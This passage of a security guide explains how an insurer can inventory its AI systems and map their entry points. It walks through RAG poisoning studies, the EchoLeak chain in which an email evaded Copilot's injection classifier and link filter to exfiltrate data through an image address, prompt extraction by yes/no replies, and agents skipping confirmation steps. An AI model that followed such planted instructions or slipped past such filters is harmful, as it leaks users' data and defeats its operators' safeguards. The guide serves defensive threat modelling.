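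Some AI systems appear only in paperwork. A supplier may add an assistant to claims software an insurer bought years ago, and the only notice could be a line in the release notes. Procurement records show which suppliers to ask. Interviews with staff reveal what a system is for and who depends on it, which logs don't record. However, staff who have hidden their use of AI from their employer may not admit it to the security team. Asking a claims handler how she summarises a long file will probably work better than asking whether she uses unapproved software, especially if she knows an honest answer won't get her into trouble.

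### From findings to one record per system

Suppose the insurer's first search produces six findings:

| Finding | Source | Identifiers | What the team does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in the production account | Cloud listing | svc-claims, host name | Links it to the claims assistant |
| Daily calls to a language model | Gateway log | svc-claims, key number | Links it to the claims assistant |
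| A file naming the conversion server | Code scan | Repository name | Links it once a developer confirms that the assistant runs this code |
| Look-ups of a model provider's address | DNS log | Laptop number | Creates a new record |
| A desktop agent with access to a mailbox | Endpoint scan | Laptop number, user name | Adds it to the same new record |
| An "AI summary" feature in the claims software | Supplier's release notes | Contract number | Creates another new record |

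Two findings belong together if they share an account, a key, a host or a repository. A similar name isn't enough. If the same code runs twice under two accounts, the team should keep two records, because the accounts may have different permissions and therefore reach different assets.

Matching servers by network address can miss duplicates. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates by address and port, then checked 1,118 of the remaining servers by hand and excluded 387 of them as redundant, for example because a domain name and a numerical address led to the same server. Padilla instead matched servers by their full web address, which reduced 972 sightings over four scans to 640 servers.

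A finding also needs to be confirmed before it counts as a system. Zhou and colleagues started with 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected devices. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP session, and only 7,973 replied as an MCP server should. Two researchers then checked a random sample of 100 of these and found one mistake.

*AI Trust OS* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI systems, shows how to automate this step. A program regularly reads the monitoring data that AI systems send and checks each sender's name against the registry. If a sender isn't listed, the program creates a record marked "pending review", notes how it discovered the system, and prompts an administrator to assign an owner and a risk level. The program can only discover systems that send monitoring data, which a forgotten test server probably doesn't. The "pending review" status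 is still worth copying because it lets the team enter the laptop agent in the register the day it is found and fill in the details later.

When sources contradict each other, which one to believe depends on the register field. A current settings export is better evidence than a design document for what an account may do, and logs are better evidence than a listing for whether a system is running. The owner usually knows best what the system is for. A newer finding should replace an older one only if both come from the same kind of source, so an interview from today doesn't override last week's settings export.

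Finding nothing in one source rarely contradicts a finding in another. If the gateway log contains no calls from an agent in the cloud listing, the agent may be idle or may be bypassing the gateway, and someone should find out which. When sources do conflict, the team should assume the more dangerous value until someone resolves the conflict. For example, if the head of claims believes that the AI summary feature is off but the release notes describe it as on by default, the team should treat it as on until someone checks the settings page.

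### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework that many companies use to organise their security work. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The document, NIST IR 8596, is only a preliminary draft, which was published on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026, according to NIST's publication page. NIST has since renamed the project the *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", so it is safest to cite the document by its number. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026, but the project page lists no newer draft and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

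The draft divides its advice into three columns: securing AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend") and resisting attacks that use AI ("Thwart"). The claims assistant belongs under "Secure". For software inventories (entry ID.AM-02), the draft recommends only standard practice in that column and warns that AI embedded in purchased systems can be hard to identify. The "Defend" column has more useful advice, which is that inventories should include AI models, APIs, keys, agents and data, and "their integrations and permissions". This advice is for AI that a company uses for defence, but an insurer has just as much reason to record the keys and permissions of its claims assistant.

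The draft gives three asset-management entries its highest priority for securing AI systems. ID.AM-03 recommends sorting network traffic into four groups: internal traffic from people, from ordinary automated processes and from AI, and external traffic. It also recommends tracking traffic to model registries and dataset sources, which at the insurer would include the hub that supplies E5. AI traffic is easy to separate from other automated traffic if agents have their own accounts or use a gateway, but an agent on a laptop that works under its user's login will look much like the user. ID.AM-07 covers inventories of data and records of its origin, because unexplained changes to a dataset may be a sign of tampering. ID.AM-08 covers managing systems and data throughout their life, with an emphasis on data quality.

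The entries cover what an inventory should contain, but not how to find an unregistered agent or how often to check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in 2026 with five partner agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand). It recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a trusted registry of agents, and periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are actually running. It also recommends that systems refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. This advice is mainly for developers, though the guidance suggests that operators use it when choosing agents.

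For outside components, the agencies want another trusted registry and a list of approved tools and versions. The register can hold both in its components table, and an AI bill of materials can supply some of the rows. Operators should also log changes to identities and privileges and audit them regularly. The agencies illustrate the need with a procurement agent whose permissions the company reviewed only at first deployment. They don't specify how often to compare or audit.

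### What scans of the internet have found

Academic scans count real systems, which makes them better evidence than surveys. They can't show whether a system's owner knows about it, so they measure exposure rather than shadow AI. Many of the systems do seem to have been exposed by accident, though.

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on a user's own machine, has no built-in login. When installed directly, it accepts connections only from the same machine, but the standard command for running its official Docker image (a ready-made package) lets it accept them from any network. A developer who copies that command onto a cloud machine without a firewall exposes the model to the public internet. Anyone who finds it can use the machine's computing power and add or delete models.

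Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, checked every public IPv4 address (the older and still common kind of internet address) for Ollama daily from February 2025 to February 2026, missing three days. They found it at 152,137 addresses. The number online rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last. About 26 per cent of the addresses appeared on only one day, and 10 per cent appeared on 90 days or more. One server can account for several addresses, because a cloud machine can get a new address when it restarts. The scan couldn't detect servers behind firewalls or on a non-standard port.

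Many servers ran old versions, and their owners rarely updated them. For five known security flaws, Xu and colleagues identified the addresses running a version from before the fix and checked them again at the end of the study. Between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent had upgraded. For one flaw that let attackers bypass authentication, the overall share of servers on an older version still fell from 61 to 41 per cent within two months of the fix, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. A security team that tracks only the average version across its company could therefore miss a machine that nobody maintains.

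An earlier study, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), tested what strangers can do with such servers. In a sample of 384 calls, 75 per cent of attempts to list a server's models succeeded without a login, as did 57 per cent of attempts to generate text.

The results for MCP servers are more worrying, because these servers often connect to databases and other services. Zhou and colleagues found that 3,233 of their 7,973 servers, or 41 per cent, let anyone use their tools without a login. They examined a random sample of these and found mostly tests and demonstrations that didn't appear to contain sensitive data. However, one server that was supposed to be internal let anyone who could connect to it query a company's customer database, which held more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Zhou and colleagues don't give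 the sample size, so it is unclear how common such cases are.

Padilla's preprint reports that 91.8 per cent of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. In the only scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credentials, Padilla found 106 out of 464, or 23 per cent. This is well below the share that Zhou and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the two studies collected servers differently. Both studies probably undercount the total number of servers, as the scanning company Censys detected more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May 2026.

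The insurer can run the same checks on its own addresses from outside its network, by looking for Ollama's standard port (11434) and sending the opening MCP message to its web services. This takes little effort and could reveal the developer's forgotten test server. It won't find the laptop agent or the claims assistant itself, because neither accepts MCP connections from the internet.

### Keeping the records current

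Some changes to a system can open new attack paths, so they should trigger a review as soon as they happen:

| Change | What to review | Where the change shows up |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | What the agent can now do, and any new exit point | Code or agent settings |
| Wider permission | Every path through that account | Identity provider's change log |
| New model version | Test results for controls that depend on the model | Gateway log, supplier's notice |
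| New data source | Who can write to it | Retrieval settings |
| New MCP server | Who runs it, what it returns and what it receives | MCP configuration file |

A new model version is on the list even though it changes no permissions. If the insurer has tested whether the assistant ignores instructions hidden in emails, the result applies only to the model version it tested. The evidence row should therefore name the version, and the control should go back to "untested" when the version changes.

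The operator of an MCP server can also change the tools it offers without the customer changing anything. Padilla's testing program checks for this by requesting a server's tool list twice in one session and comparing the names and input formats. The insurer could save the conversion server's tool list, including the descriptions that the model reads, and compare it with a fresh copy every day.

A program can also compare permissions. Let R be the set of permissions in the register and A the set that the systems actually grant. Two differences matter:

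- A \ R contains permissions that exist but aren't in the register, so the path table may be missing open paths.
- R \ A contains permissions that are in the register but no longer exist, so the path table may show paths that have closed.

Suppose a developer gives svc-claims write access to the wiki index (A4) to fix a fault and forgets to remove it. The next comparison puts this permission in A \ R. The owner must then remove or record it, and recording it would show that an outsider's email might now lead to false handling rules. The comparison works only if A includes permissions that an account inherits from groups and roles, since the developer may have added svc-claims to a group without changing the account itself.

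The comparison detects only differences. PERM-1 lets the assistant read every customer's record, although the head of claims has said that one record is enough. Because PERM-1 is both in the register and in force, it would pass every day. To find such permissions, the team must compare A with what the task needs, which takes judgement, or with what the account has used according to the logs. A permission unused for three months is a good candidate for removal, unless it exists for a rare event such as a yearly audit.

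Facts that no program can check need an expiry date. An interview about what a system is for might stay valid for six months, and a supplier's statement for a year. These periods are a matter of judgement and should be shorter for systems with more dangerous permissions. When a row expires, its value should change to "unknown", and any path that depends on it should remain in the register. Deleting the row would make the system look safer just because nobody had checked it.

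Permissions that expire are even better. The Five Eyes agencies recommend short-lived credentials and time limits on authority that one agent passes to another. If access to the mail tool ends after 90 days unless the owner renews it, a forgotten system loses that access even if nobody finds it.

All of this depends on someone responding. Each system's owner should be a team or a role, such as the Claims IT team, so that the record still has an owner when a person leaves. The insurer should also decide in advance what to do with a system that nobody claims. It could give staff two weeks to come forward, then suspend the system's credentials and see who reports a problem. Suspending is safer than deleting, because the system may turn out to be important.

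### Whether a list of agents can ever be current

Agents may appear and disappear so quickly that any inventory is out of date as soon as someone finishes it. Padilla's scans support this. Of the 464 MCP servers confirmed in one scan, 193 were unreachable three days later, although a single failed check can't show whether a server is gone for good or was briefly offline. Agents can also start other agents to do parts of a task. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that agents speed up the growth of shadow IT by creating further artifacts, and that this growth becomes exponential beyond a certain threshold. The paper supports this with a simple model and calls detection necessary but not sufficient for staying below the threshold.

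The objection is strongest against a list of individual running agents, which a register doesn't need. If the insurer starts a hundred copies of the claims assistant, all use svc-claims, the same tools and the same entry points, so one record covers them. The register only goes out of date when one of those shared parts changes.

For systems that are new and not just copies, the chance of finding them depends on how often the team looks. If a server is online for d days in a row and the team scans every k days, the chance that at least one scan catches it is

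P = min(1, d/k)

provided that the server starts at a random time between scans. In the data from Xu and colleagues, half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. A weekly scan would catch a server that runs for five days in a row about 71 per cent of the time and a one-day server only 14 per cent of the time. With monthly scans, the chances fall to about 17 and 3 per cent. Both schedules would catch a server that stays up for 90 days. Logs that record the creation of each cloud resource do better than scans, because the entry remains after the server has gone.

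Commercial tools are also moving towards continuous discovery. Microsoft (2026) announced that from June its security product would map each agent to the devices it runs on, its MCP servers, its identities and the cloud resources those identities can reach. Such a map could automatically fill in much of the components and permissions tables. It wouldn't show who can edit the wiki or send the assistant an email, so someone would still have to work out the entry points and the actors who can use them.

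If the insurer applies the Five Eyes rule of refusing access to unregistered agents, an agent that the team has never heard of can't read customer records, so its developer has a good reason to register it. The rule doesn't stop the claims handler's laptop agent, because that agent uses her login and its requests look like they come from an employee who is allowed to make them. The insurer could block unapproved agents on its own laptops, but it would still have to rely on her to mention one on her phone.

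The register should also record when each source was last checked and what it covers. *AI Trust OS* proposes logging all discovery runs, even those that find nothing new. With such a log, a reader can tell whether the insurer has no agents on its laptops or has never scanned them.

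## Entry points in LLM applications and document retrieval

Once the team knows that a system exists, one way to find its entry points is to follow data through it and ask at each step who could have written what arrives there. Security teams usually draw this as a data flow diagram. Boxes stand for people and outside systems, circles for programs that process data, pairs of parallel lines for data stores, and arrows for data moving between them. A dashed line across an arrow marks a trust boundary.

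### One question, step by step

Suppose a customer types into the insurer's chat: "Hail dented my car. Do I need a repair bill before you pay?" In words, the diagram for the answer looks like this:

1. The customer's browser sends the question to the claims assistant. The question crosses from a machine the customer controls to one the insurer controls. The login shows who sent the text, but not whether the text is harmless.
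2. The assistant begins the context with its system prompt, the standing instructions that its developers wrote. The prompt comes from a settings file, so the boundary runs between the people who may edit that file and everyone else.
3. The retriever searches the wiki index and adds the five closest passages. Text that any employee with wiki rights may have written now sits next to the developers' instructions.
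4. The assistant adds the customer's record. The insurer wrote most of it, but the customer filled in the name and address.
5. The model reads the whole context and produces its output. There is no boundary inside the context.
6. A program reads the output and either displays it or carries out a tool call. Text that strangers may have influenced becomes something a computer acts on.
7. The reply goes to the customer's browser (X2) and a copy goes into the log. The insurer can't control who reads the reply after that.

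Teams easily overlook the boundary at step 6, because the model and the program that reads its output both belong to the insurer. *SoK* treats the model at this point as an untrusted code generator, whose output needs checking before anything executes it. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), by a consultant at the security firm NCC Group, goes further. It advises designers to count the model itself as a potential threat actor and to give it access only to what they would be willing to give an attacker.

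### What each stage lets in

| Way in | What an actor must be able to do | What it affects | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed message | Use the chat | The current conversation | Login, length limit, what the sender sees in return |
| Files and images | Send an attachment | The context, through the converted text | Accepted formats, who converts them |
| Hidden text | Format text so that people overlook it | The context, and any human check of the original | Whether conversion keeps it, which version the approver sees |
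| Profile fields | Edit their own name or address | Every later answer about that customer | Which fields the customer can edit |
| System prompt | Edit the settings file | Every conversation | Editors, version, any secrets in it |
| Logs | Send any message that the system logs | The log viewer, and any AI system that reads logs | Readers, retention period, how the viewer displays text |
| Output | Influence any text in the context | The browser, database or program that receives the output | Output format, what processes it, permitted addresses |

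An actor who types into the chat can learn something even from a very limited reply. In an example from nccdavid, an application rates jokes and replies only "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker asks it to reply "funny" if its system prompt begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet, then uses similar questions to work out the prompt letter by letter. If the insurer replaced the assistant's free-text replies with two fixed messages, that would slow a leak but might not stop it, so X2 should stay in the register.

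A team might overlook profile fields as an entry point because they come from the insurer's own database. Some applications join a user's details with line breaks before passing them to the model. A user who types a line break and an invented field into his details may get the model to accept the field as genuine. At the insurer, a customer could try to add a higher policy limit after his street name.

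Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, points out that even a plain text file can contain an indirect prompt injection, as can images, audio and video if the model accepts them. Attackers can hide the text from people by using white text on a white background or characters that don't print. If the claims assistant's conversion server (E4) keeps a white sentence when it converts a repair bill to plain text, the sentence loses its colour and looks like any other line to the model. The person who approves the payment opens the original bill and sees nothing unusual.

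Anyone who can edit the system prompt can change how the assistant treats every customer, so the register should list those people and the prompt version in use. It should also record whether the prompt contains passwords or keys, because users may be able to get the model to repeat them.

Logs hold copies of the context, including customers' data, so anyone who can read the logs can read that data without access to the database. Logs also carry text written by outsiders into other systems. If a log viewer renders HTML, a chat message could run code in an administrator's browser. If the insurer later uses another AI system to summarise its logs, every chat message becomes an entry point to that system.

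How dangerous the output is depends on the program that receives it. Many chat windows display Markdown, a notation that turns plain characters into links, headings and images. A browser loads an image by sending a request to its address, which can contain data from the context. A link sends the same kind of request when the user clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a researcher discovered in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot look up sensitive information in the inbox and put it into a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

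The model's output can also go to a program that expects a fixed format. If the insurer exported payment requests as a comma-separated file, an extra comma in the output might move a number into the wrong column. If the model wrote whole database queries, SQL injection would again be possible, because parameterised queries prevent it only where a programmer has written the command and the model just fills in values.

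### From the wiki to the context

Retrieval needs a closer look than a single step in the diagram, because text passes through six stages before the model reads it.

The ingestion program copies pages from the wiki into the index. An actor who can edit a page or add a source to the program's list can put text in the index. The register should record the sources, who can write to each, and how often the program runs. The index may keep the old text of a corrected wiki page until the next run.

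The next program splits each page into passages, often called chunks. Whoever writes the page controls its text but usually not where the program splits it. The team should check whether each chunk keeps its page's title, author and access label, because later stages can't enforce an access label that splitting has removed. The embedding model (E5) then processes each chunk.

Storage is a separate entry point because an account that can write directly to the index can bypass the wiki and its edit history. *SoK* lists the indexing programs and the stores of a company's own documents among the components that, if compromised, undermine the security of the whole system. The register should list every account that can write to the index, including the copying program's account.

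At the search stage, an actor has to write text similar enough to a question for the retriever to return it. Many systems add a reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved passages by relevance and passes on only the top few.

Access filtering should remove passages that the user has no right to read. Without it, a question can bring up restricted documents. *SoK* compares this to an old website flaw in which changing a number in the address brings up someone else's record.

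### Three faults that need separate rows

When the assistant gives a harmful answer based on the wiki, the fault could be one of three, and each needs a different repair:

| Fault | Example | Actor and way in | What the actor reaches | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted content | A false rule that hail claims need no repair bill | T3 through E3 | The wiki index (A4), then payment requests (A2) | Review of changes to handling rules |
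| Hidden instructions | An invisible line telling the assistant to include other customers' records in its replies | T3 through E3 | Customers' records (A1), out through X1 or X2 | Narrower permissions for svc-claims, limits on recipients |
| Retrieval that ignores permissions | A customer asks how the insurer detects fraud and gets a page meant for investigators | T2 through E1 | The contents of restricted pages | A filter on what the assistant may retrieve for each asker |

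If the team had a single row called "RAG poisoning", it might install a filter that looks for instructions and mark the row done. The filter wouldn't detect the false rule, which reads like every other rule in the wiki. It wouldn't help with the investigators' page either, since nobody has tampered with it and the customer has only asked a question.

A4 covers the integrity of the index but not the secrecy of the pages, so the team needs to add another row to the asset table if the wiki contains restricted pages.

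*Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026) describes a team that thoroughly tested a support bot's chat input and scanned its answers for secrets, but never checked the documents it retrieved. An attacker with write access to those documents got in through them. Bahmad recommends checking that each retrieved passage belongs to the right tenant (the customer organisation whose data the system is meant to use) and contains nothing that looks like an instruction. The tenant check either passes or fails, so a team can test it reliably. The search for instructions relies on guessing how they will be worded, so the register should rate its expected effect as "hinders" rather than "blocks".

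The insurer's customers have no wiki account, so strictly filtering by the asker's rights would remove every handling rule that the assistant needs. The insurer would have to mark which pages the assistant may use for customers and include only those in the customer index.

### How well planted text survives the search

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a handful of false texts could matter in a database of millions. Their attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it, and can add texts to the database but can't read it or query the model. In the harder of their two settings, the attacker also doesn't know which retriever the system uses.

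A planted text has to satisfy two conditions. The search must return it for the chosen question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part for each condition and joined them:

P = S ⊕ I

The planted text is P = S ⊕ I, where S is the part that gets it retrieved, I is the part that contains the falsehood, and ⊕ means that one follows the other. When the attacker doesn't know the retriever, S is the question itself, since no other text resembles the question more closely. GPT-4 wrote the false part in about 30 words and needed fewer than three attempts on average.

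For each of 100 factual questions, the researchers planted five texts in a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Each text combined the question with a falsehood. Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97 per cent of the questions. When the texts contained only the question, the search always returned them but just 3 per cent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 69 per cent when they contained only the falsehood.

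The design favoured the attacker in that the system passed five passages to the model and the attacker had planted five, so nearly everything the model read was false. *CorruptRAG*, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plants only one text per question and still outperformed earlier attacks. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and found that they worked well on standard datasets but much less well on expanded versions.

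Splitting and reranking also get in the attacker's way. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's relevance survives splitting:

R = max s(q, c) / s(q, D)

Here s(q, D) is the similarity between the question q and the whole document D, and the numerator is the similarity between q and the best chunk c. At a chunk size of 128, the median R for PoisonedRAG was 0.32. All 100 documents fell below 0.70, the level at which rerankers reliably pass a chunk on. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack in which every chunk makes sense on its own, with a median R of 0.81.

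Listing the splitter as a control in the register would therefore be a mistake. *Confundo* (2026) notes that earlier attacks still work on documents too short to need splitting, and an employee who can edit the wiki can write a short page.

These results concern planted falsehoods, whereas *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden instructions. In its test, an attacker edits a product description to get a shopping assistant to recommend the product. Earlier tests gave the edited description directly to the model, but this study put it back into the catalogue and ran the whole search. When the attacked products were in tenth place, about a fifth of the edited descriptions dropped out at the retrieval stage. Attacks that add strings computed from a model's internals succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time across the whole process, but instructions refined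 using another language model remained effective.

The reranker in this study was a language model, and all seven attacks raised the product's ranking when retrieval was held fixed. Such a reranker needs its own row in the components table because it reads untrusted text before the main model does. The study covers product search with one small model, so the insurer can learn little about its wiki from the percentages.

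### EchoLeak as a series of boundary crossings

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot named by Aim Security's researchers, combined several of these entry and exit points. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the company's own account, describes the attack in enough detail to follow the data from one boundary to the next. The attacker has no account at the target company and can't use Copilot.

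1. From the internet to the mailbox: the attacker sends an employee an email. Any sender's address will do.
2. From the mailbox to the context: Copilot searches the employee's mail when the employee asks it something. The attacker can't know the question in advance, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many office topics, one of which would probably match. Microsoft had a classifier to keep prompt injections out. The email was worded as a request to its human reader and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
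3. From the email to the company's data: the instructions direct the model to the most sensitive information elsewhere in its context. No safeguard separated the email from that information.
4. From the model to the answer: the model puts the information into a web address in its reply. Copilot removed ordinary outside links, but its filter missed a less common notation for them.
5. From the answer to the browser: the address belongs to an image, which the browser tries to load without a click.
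6. From the browser to the attacker: the page allowed images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it forwarded the information to the attacker's server.

Ravia calls step 3 an "LLM scope violation" and considers it a new kind of attack. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, sees no new pattern and no need for a new term. The name matters little for a register, as long as the row shows that an outsider's email and confidential files share one context.

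"Zero-click" here means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they did have to ask Copilot a question in the course of normal work.

The repair took longer than the few days ByteByteGo gives. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed the fix on its servers in May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June and, as SC Media reported, said users didn't need to do anything.

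GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record, lists two severity scores out of 10 for the flaw, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft judged that the damage crosses a trust boundary by extending beyond the authority of the vulnerable component, but the database's analysts disagreed. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity. A team that copies a severity score into its register should therefore note who assigned it.

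Three of the six crossings had a check, and all three checks failed. The classifier and the link filter missed what they were meant to detect. The list of approved domains worked as configured, but it included a service that could forward requests elsewhere. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which reduce the chance of an attack, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack can't succeed. The domain list is deterministic, but its guarantee covered only the first server to receive the request. An exit point's row should therefore record whether an approved recipient can pass data on.

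The claims assistant would be easier to attack than Copilot because it can send emails on its own (X1). EchoLeak needed steps 4 to 6 because Copilot couldn't do this. The insurer should also note which machine sends the data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own browser and network monitoring might have shown nothing.

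### The rows for E1, E2 and E3

The table below adds the new facts about inbound email to the earlier record. It also adds separate rows for the chat and the wiki, which are displayed as columns here. COMP-2 is a new component, the retriever that searches the wiki index.

| Field | E1: customer chat | E2: inbound email | E3: staff wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Claims assistant (COMP-1) | Claims assistant (COMP-1) | Wiki retriever (COMP-2) |
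| Channel | Chat, with attachments | Email, with attachments | Document |
| Login needed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open to | T2 | T1, T2 | T3 |
| Trust boundary | TB-2: customer's browser to COMP-1 | TB-1: public email to COMP-1 | TB-3: wiki editors to the index |
| Check at the crossing | Login | None | Login |
| Text reaches the context | Yes, at once | Yes, at once | Yes, when a search returns the passage |
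| How long it lasts | One conversation, or longer through the notes | One claim, or longer through the notes | Until someone corrects the page and the index updates |
| Faults to test | Direct injection; retrieval that ignores permissions | Indirect injection; hidden text in attachments | Planted rules; hidden instructions |
| Still unknown | Which profile fields reach the context | Whether conversion keeps hidden text | Whether the index contains restricted pages; whether chunks keep access labels |
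| Owner | Claims IT team | Claims IT team | Head of claims |

The team can resolve most of the unknowns in an afternoon. To check whether hidden text survives conversion, someone can put a harmless sentence in white text into a test bill, send it in and read what the conversion server returns. To check whether the customer chat can retrieve restricted wiki pages, someone can create a restricted page containing an unusual word, wait for the next indexing run and ask the chat about that word.

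The wiki's "T3" entry also needs checking with the staff. If claims handlers paste customers' letters into wiki pages as examples, outsiders and customers can also get text into the index, and T1 and T2 belong in that cell too.

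## Entry points in agents: tools, memory, credentials and other agents

If the claims assistant only answered questions, an instruction hidden in an email could do harm only through the answer. But its tools also let it act on the instruction. The tools are entry points too, because the assistant reads their descriptions before using them and their results afterwards.

### One turn of the agent loop

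*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's work into eight stages, from reading the request to reflecting on its own output. Four steps are enough for finding entry points: the agent plans, chooses a tool, executes the call and updates its state.

Here the email starts the assistant's turn, so the sender decides when the assistant runs as well as what it reads. A schedule can also start a turn. If the insurer had the assistant go through all open claims every night and chase missing bills, text that did nothing on arrival could take effect overnight, with no employee watching. Monitoring alerts can be triggers too. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack on agents that manage IT systems, in which false entries in the monitoring data misled agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 90 per cent of attempts on average. For each trigger, the register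 should record who can set it off, who can change it and what the agent reads when it starts.

Next, the model plans using the email, its instructions and its notes, and an attacker can try to add a step to the plan. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise an email thread, where one email contains a request to forward the thread to all contacts as well. Each step looks like ordinary office work, so a filter for harmful text may find nothing.

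The model chooses a tool by reading descriptions written by each tool's author. A description can contain hidden instructions or simply praise the tool. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard format without persuasive language. In one attack that Shahriar and colleagues report, planted tool documents led GPT-4o to choose the attacker's tool in up to 96.7 per cent of cases.

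The model then writes the arguments, which are the values it passes to the tool, such as a customer number for a lookup, a recipient for an email, or an amount and a bank account for a payment. If the tool's code uses these values without checking them, an attacker who influences the model can exploit ordinary software flaws through it. Shahriar and colleagues cite an automated test of 20 open-source agents that found 34 previously unknown flaws of this kind, including SQL injection. Arguments are safest when the model doesn't write them, so the insurer's program could take the customer number from the open claim, where no wording in an email could change it. The register should therefore record whether the model, a program or a person supplies each sensitive argument.

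After the tool runs, its result goes back into the context. The conversion server (E4) returns the text of the repair bill, which the customer or the garage wrote and the server's operator could have altered. A database lookup can also return text written by a stranger, for example in a comment field. Chu calls the underlying fault "principal trust inversion". Developers usually intend the developer to have the most authority, followed by the operator, the user and finally text from the agent's surroundings, but most agents add tool results to the context without marking them as less trustworthy. Chu traces every surveyed attack on tool use to this fault and argues that defences without trust labels treat only its symptoms.

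Ye and colleagues showed in experiments on role confusion that a model can misjudge who wrote a passage even when the developer has labelled it, so the register should rate such labels as "hinders". Limiting an account's permissions treats a symptom, in Chu's sense, but it reduces the harm whether or not the model follows the labels.

Finally, the agent updates its state, for example by adding to its notes on the claim.

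### What to record about each tool

The team should be able to answer five questions about each tool: what can it read, what can it change, whose identity does it use, can anyone undo the action, and who approves it? The permissions table already holds part of the answer, so a tool's row should link to it and add only what is missing. Put together, the answers for the claims assistant look like this:

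| Tool | Can read | Can change | Identity | Can anyone undo it? | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer lookup | All customers' records (A1) | Nothing | svc-claims | No, once the data has left | Nobody |
| Payment request | Unknown | The queue of requests (A2) | svc-claims | Yes, until the insurer pays | A claims handler, according to the design document |
| Send email | Nothing | Nothing inside the insurer, but sends data out (X1) | svc-claims | No | Nobody |
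| Document conversion | Attachments the assistant sends | The text the assistant reads | A key issued by the supplier | No, the supplier has received the document | Nobody |
| Wiki search | All indexed pages | Nothing | svc-claims | No, once the text has left | Nobody |
| Claim notes | Earlier notes | Notes | svc-claims | Only if someone can find the false notes | Nobody |

Letting an agent use a tool without approval can be unsafe even if the tool only reads data, though teams often require approval only for tools that write. As the table shows, a mistaken payment request does no harm until someone pays it, but nobody can recall a customer record once it has been emailed. Some tools are also more dangerous in combination than alone.

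An approval prompt is a control, but an attacker can also use it to influence the approver. If the assistant writes the summary the claims handler reads, an attacker who has misled the assistant may also control how the handler sees the claim. A payment form should take the amount and bank account directly from the request and show them next to the original bill. The system should also lock the request after approval so that the assistant can't change the bank account.

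Whether the model decides when to ask for approval matters just as much. Shahriar and colleagues report tests of computer-use agents, which operate a screen with clicks and keystrokes. The model in these agents determined whether an action was risky enough to need confirmation. Some agents skipped confirmation when a request was presented as serving an accessibility need, and splitting a sensitive action into several steps suppressed confirmation altogether. The insurer's payment system should therefore refuse every request that lacks a handler's approval, whatever risk the model assigns to it.

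Approvers also get tired, and their approval means little if they have 400 claims to get through. Chu notes that the quality of human review falls as the volume rises, so the register should include the number of requests each approver handles in a day.

### The confused deputy and whose identity the agent uses

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies illustrate the confused deputy with an imaginary company that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Over time, other agents start to rely on the agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool the agent uses, and sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because they show a trusted agent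 using its own permissions.

The tool seemed low-risk because the company considered only the tool's own permissions. The attacker needed only to use the tool to influence an agent with much broader permissions. The insurer could easily make the same mistake with its conversion server. The server has no access to the customer database, so a review of the server alone would probably rate it harmless, but its text goes to an assistant that can read every customer's record.

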